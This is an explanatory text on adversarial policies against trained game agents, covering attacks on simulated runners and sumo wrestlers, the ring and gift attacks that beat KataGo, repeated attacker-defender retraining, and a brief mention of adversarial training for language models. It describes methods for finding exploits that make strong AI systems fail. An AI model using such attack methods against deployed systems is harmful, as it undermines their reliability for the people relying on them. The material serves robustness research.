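If a strong chess network loses to a certain gambit because it has forgotten the refutation, some earlier checkpoint should still beat the gambit. If it loses because training is cycling, later checkpoints should alternate between beating the gambit and losing to it. For example, checkpoints 10 and 30 might beat it while 20 and 40 lose.

If the network has overfitted, it should beat the version of the gambit that its training opponents played but lose to a different version. Networks from independent runs should then have different weaknesses, because each run had different opponents. If the gambit never appeared in training, no checkpoint should beat it, and other runs of the same program may well share the weakness.

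| Why the defence is missing | Checkpoints from the same run | Independent runs | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | An earlier one resists, later ones don't | May or may not share the weakness | Contain the attack early on, then stop |
| Cycling | Resistance comes and goes | Lose the defence at different times | Contain the attack at intervals |
| Overfitting | Resist only their training opponents' version | Have different weaknesses | Contain one version of the attack |
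| Attack never met | None resists | Often share the weakness | Don't contain the attack |

A network can overfit to its co-trained opponents and also never have met a particular attack, as with the earlier Go network that always fought over the corners. Cross-play exposed its weakness because another run had produced an opponent that played in the centre. If no run produces the attack, cross-play can't expose the weakness, and someone has to search for the attack.

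An earlier checkpoint can also resist an attack without having learned a defence. An attack trained against the latest network may fail against an older one because the older one plays differently. A fairer test trains a new attacker against the older checkpoint with the same budget. Another test, which needs less compute, sets up the decisive position and checks whether the checkpoint finds the right move.

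### Simulated wrestlers and runners

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked the simulated wrestlers, runners and penalty takers that Bansal and colleagues had trained against random older versions of their opponents. They froze each agent, the *victim*, and used PPO to train a new opponent, the *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary had no access to the victim's weights and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training.

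In the contest between a runner and a blocker, the adversary played the blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversary won 86 per cent of its matches, while a normally trained blocker won 47 per cent.

To find out why, the researchers hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's input with a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99 per cent of the time, although it lost 78 per cent of its matches against the normal blocker. The runner could therefore get past the adversary, but seeing the adversary's position disrupted its movements.

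These results form a cycle among four policies. The adversary beats the runner, the runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blinded runner, and the blinded runner beats the adversary. The results don't show that the runner's strategy cycled during training.

Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of their matches in this contest and in sumo. The adversary had to find the positions that made the runner's network fail.

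In sumo, an adversary loses if it falls, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of matches. Against victims trained with two other seeds, the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of matches, less often than normal opponents did. Overfitting would produce such differences between training runs, but three victims are too few to establish a pattern.

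Gleave and colleagues argue that the agents they attacked didn't depend on their training partners, because they could beat a range of opponents. This is evidence against the kind of broad dependence that Lanctot and colleagues found in laser tag, but it doesn't rule out a narrower gap in what the agents learned, since all those opponents had also learned by ordinary training.

The attacks targeted only the released agents, so we don't know whether earlier checkpoints had a defence. The training pool included old opponents, which makes forgetting a less likely explanation. The best explanation is probably that no opponent in training had taken up the adversary's positions. In line with this, a statistical model of the victims' internal activity showed that it was even less typical against the adversary than against a random player.

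When the researchers retrained the runner against the adversary alone, the adversary's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner did catastrophically forget how to play against the normal blocker. Including the normal blocker in the retraining preserved most of that skill, and the normal blocker then won 57 per cent of matches, up from 48 per cent before retraining.

Neither repair held up against new adversaries, which won at least as often against the retrained runners as the first had against the original. The new adversaries won differently, by lying down and tripping the runners.

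### KataGo and the ring of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and capture a connected group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

The adversary learned through AlphaZero-style training with two main changes. It played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began against early KataGo checkpoints and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo's newest network was superhuman with more than 128 visits.

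One adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when KataGo was behind under the official scoring. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

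Repeating the attack on the patched KataGo produced a much more robust adversarial strategy. The adversary places a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Wang and colleagues call this the *cyclic* attack because of the shape of the captured group, not because it involves strategy cycles.

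The attack also works on KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search helps, but it isn't a practical substitute for the missing defence. Searching ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions where KataGo had missed its last winning move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

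Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary plays Go so badly that a novice on the research team beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would easily beat a novice. This is a cycle involving a superhuman program, although the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles at that level.

The ring itself seems to cause KataGo's mistake. When the researchers broke a ring by changing one or two stones, the evaluations of many KataGo checkpoints changed dramatically, even though the score and the best moves stayed almost the same. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, which doesn't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as safe.

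### Which explanation fits KataGo?

Wang and colleagues tested older KataGo networks without search. The ring attack worked well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a very early one. This could look like forgetting, as if the early network had a defence that later training erased.

An expert's analysis suggests that the early network didn't recognise the trap in games against a forerunner of the ring attack. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones. Other attacks beat it easily, because it misjudged liberties in many kinds of position.

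The passing trick gave a similar false sign of forgetting. As the adversary specialised in the newest network, its win rate against the quarter-way checkpoint fell to around 22 per cent. But without search, that checkpoint lost every game to a player that made random legal moves. Preventing the checkpoint from passing early removed those losses, so the older network had the weakness too and resisted only one version of the attack.

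*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* provides the best evidence on cycling. It describes two Go programs trained from scratch, one using a convolutional network like KataGo's and the other a vision transformer. Tests on checkpoints throughout both runs showed that vulnerability to ring attacks developed early and then gave no sign of decreasing. If the programs had been cycling, we would expect this vulnerability to rise and fall.

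The vulnerability dropped each time the researchers switched to a larger transformer, because the new network started with random weights. It soon rose again as that network learned from the smaller one's games. Very weak networks therefore seem to resist the attack because they play differently, as early KataGo did. Giving the earliest checkpoints ring positions to solve would test more directly whether they ever had a defence.

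Overfitting to one run's opponents doesn't explain the weakness well either, because independently trained programs share it. Without further training, the adversary trained against KataGo won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves.

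People can adapt the attack better. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, beat both Leela Zero and KataGo playing with 100,000 visits. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

The transformer program learned only from its own games, yet at 512 visits it lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original adversary. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78 per cent of games, even when the program used 65,536 visits. Convolutional networks therefore cannot be the sole cause of the weakness.

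These results make it very unlikely that the failure is an accident of one training run, but the programs aren't fully independent, because they all follow much the same AlphaZero method. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent identical to the learner may discourage exploration. They didn't test this by training a strong program with a different method.

The remaining explanation is that the attack hardly ever occurred in training. Rings are very uncommon in normal play. Self-play could also keep attacks on them rare, because both players use the same network. If the network rates a ring as safe, neither player has much reason to try to capture it. Accidental captures would correct this error, but they may be too rare to matter.

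This explanation fits the evidence best, so the ring weakness comes mainly from a gap in KataGo's training and is not a clear case of forgetting, cycling or overfitting to one run.

### Retraining against the attacks

From December 2022, Wu started about one in 1,250 of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo network that used search. KataGo could therefore learn a defence from a small amount of relevant practice.

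Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved networks, and it started winning again. It still captured a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* continued the contest against later networks. The table shows the strongest ring attack in each round. A GPU-day is one day of computation on one V100 graphics processor.

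| KataGo network | Additional training for the attack | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

KataGo showed no sign of running out of weaknesses, since the last attack had the highest win rate despite the least additional training. However, the rising win rates after May 2023 don't prove that KataGo became more vulnerable, because the researchers stopped training each attack at a different point.

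A different attack, known as the *gift* attack, won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In it, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu found that older networks misjudged these positions too, although the attack had seemed to work only on recent ones. As with the passing trick, a network could win whole games against an attacker without having a defence.

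Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91 per cent to zero, and the ring attack's from 65 to 3 per cent. The researchers then trained a new ring attack, which is listed in the table's last row.

They also tried a more systematic defence, alternately training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. The defender played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final defender could beat the attackers from the first eight rounds. But the ninth attacker, which it had never faced, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

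Two further attackers, trained without access to the earlier defenders, won 81 and 91 per cent of their games against the final defender at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. Retraining also reduced the defender's general strength to about 107 Elo below that of the original KataGo network at 4,096 visits.

All nine attackers captured rings, though the rings varied in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. A person who knew how to stop one attacker could almost certainly stop them all, but the defenders seem to have learned a separate defense against each version.

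Overfitting would produce this pattern, in which a defence works only against the training opponent's version of an attack. KataGo's original weakness came mainly from a lack of practice against rings, but the failure of the repair looks much more like overfitting.

### Is the contest a cycle or progress?

If the contest were a cycle, old attacks would start working again as the defender learned to stop new ones. In the nine-round experiment, every attacker played every defender to test this. With at least 16 visits, each defender typically beat the attacker it had just trained against and all earlier ones. Most attackers could beat the current defender and its predecessors. Both sides were therefore making progress against past opponents.

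The defenders' replay buffer helped them because it was large enough to keep the games from every earlier round. During each new round, the attackers' buffer dropped all the games from the previous one. New attackers still beat old defenders, so the attackers' skills evidently carried over without continued training on old games.

The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they were meant to beat. The researchers think these attackers got stuck improving a poor version of the attack. The defenders probably weren't unusually robust, since the ninth attacker beat them.

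The simulated runners showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Retraining protected them against the old adversary, but new adversaries beat both the retrained runners and the original ones.

In Miconi's terms, this is historical progress but not yet global progress. We can't infer from the defender's ability to beat eight known attackers how many others would work. A better measure is how much training it takes to find a new one, and the results depend on the amount of search. At 256 visits, a new attacker was winning over 60 per cent of its games against the final defender after 500 GPU-days, less training than the original adversary had needed to beat the undefended KataGo. With thousands of visits, the final defender was much harder to beat.

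*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the project, concludes that attackers needed more computation against the defended programs than against the undefended KataGo. But most of the computation for the defence went into finding attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 spent training the defenders. The researchers suggest that finding a wide variety of attacks with less computation might eventually make a full defence possible. They also suggest PSRO or DeepNash's method, which might discover ring attacks during training, but they tested neither.

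The version of the study published in April 2025 also concluded that none of the defences withstood newly trained attackers. Its newest KataGo network dates from May 2024, the month the project began releasing a larger and stronger type of network. The study didn't attack that type, so its results don't show whether KataGo still has the weakness in 2026.

*GPT-Red* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with language models. It trained attackers and defenders against each other, and the defenders got fairly steadily better at resisting attacks that were kept out of training, although the attackers often settled on a narrow range of methods.
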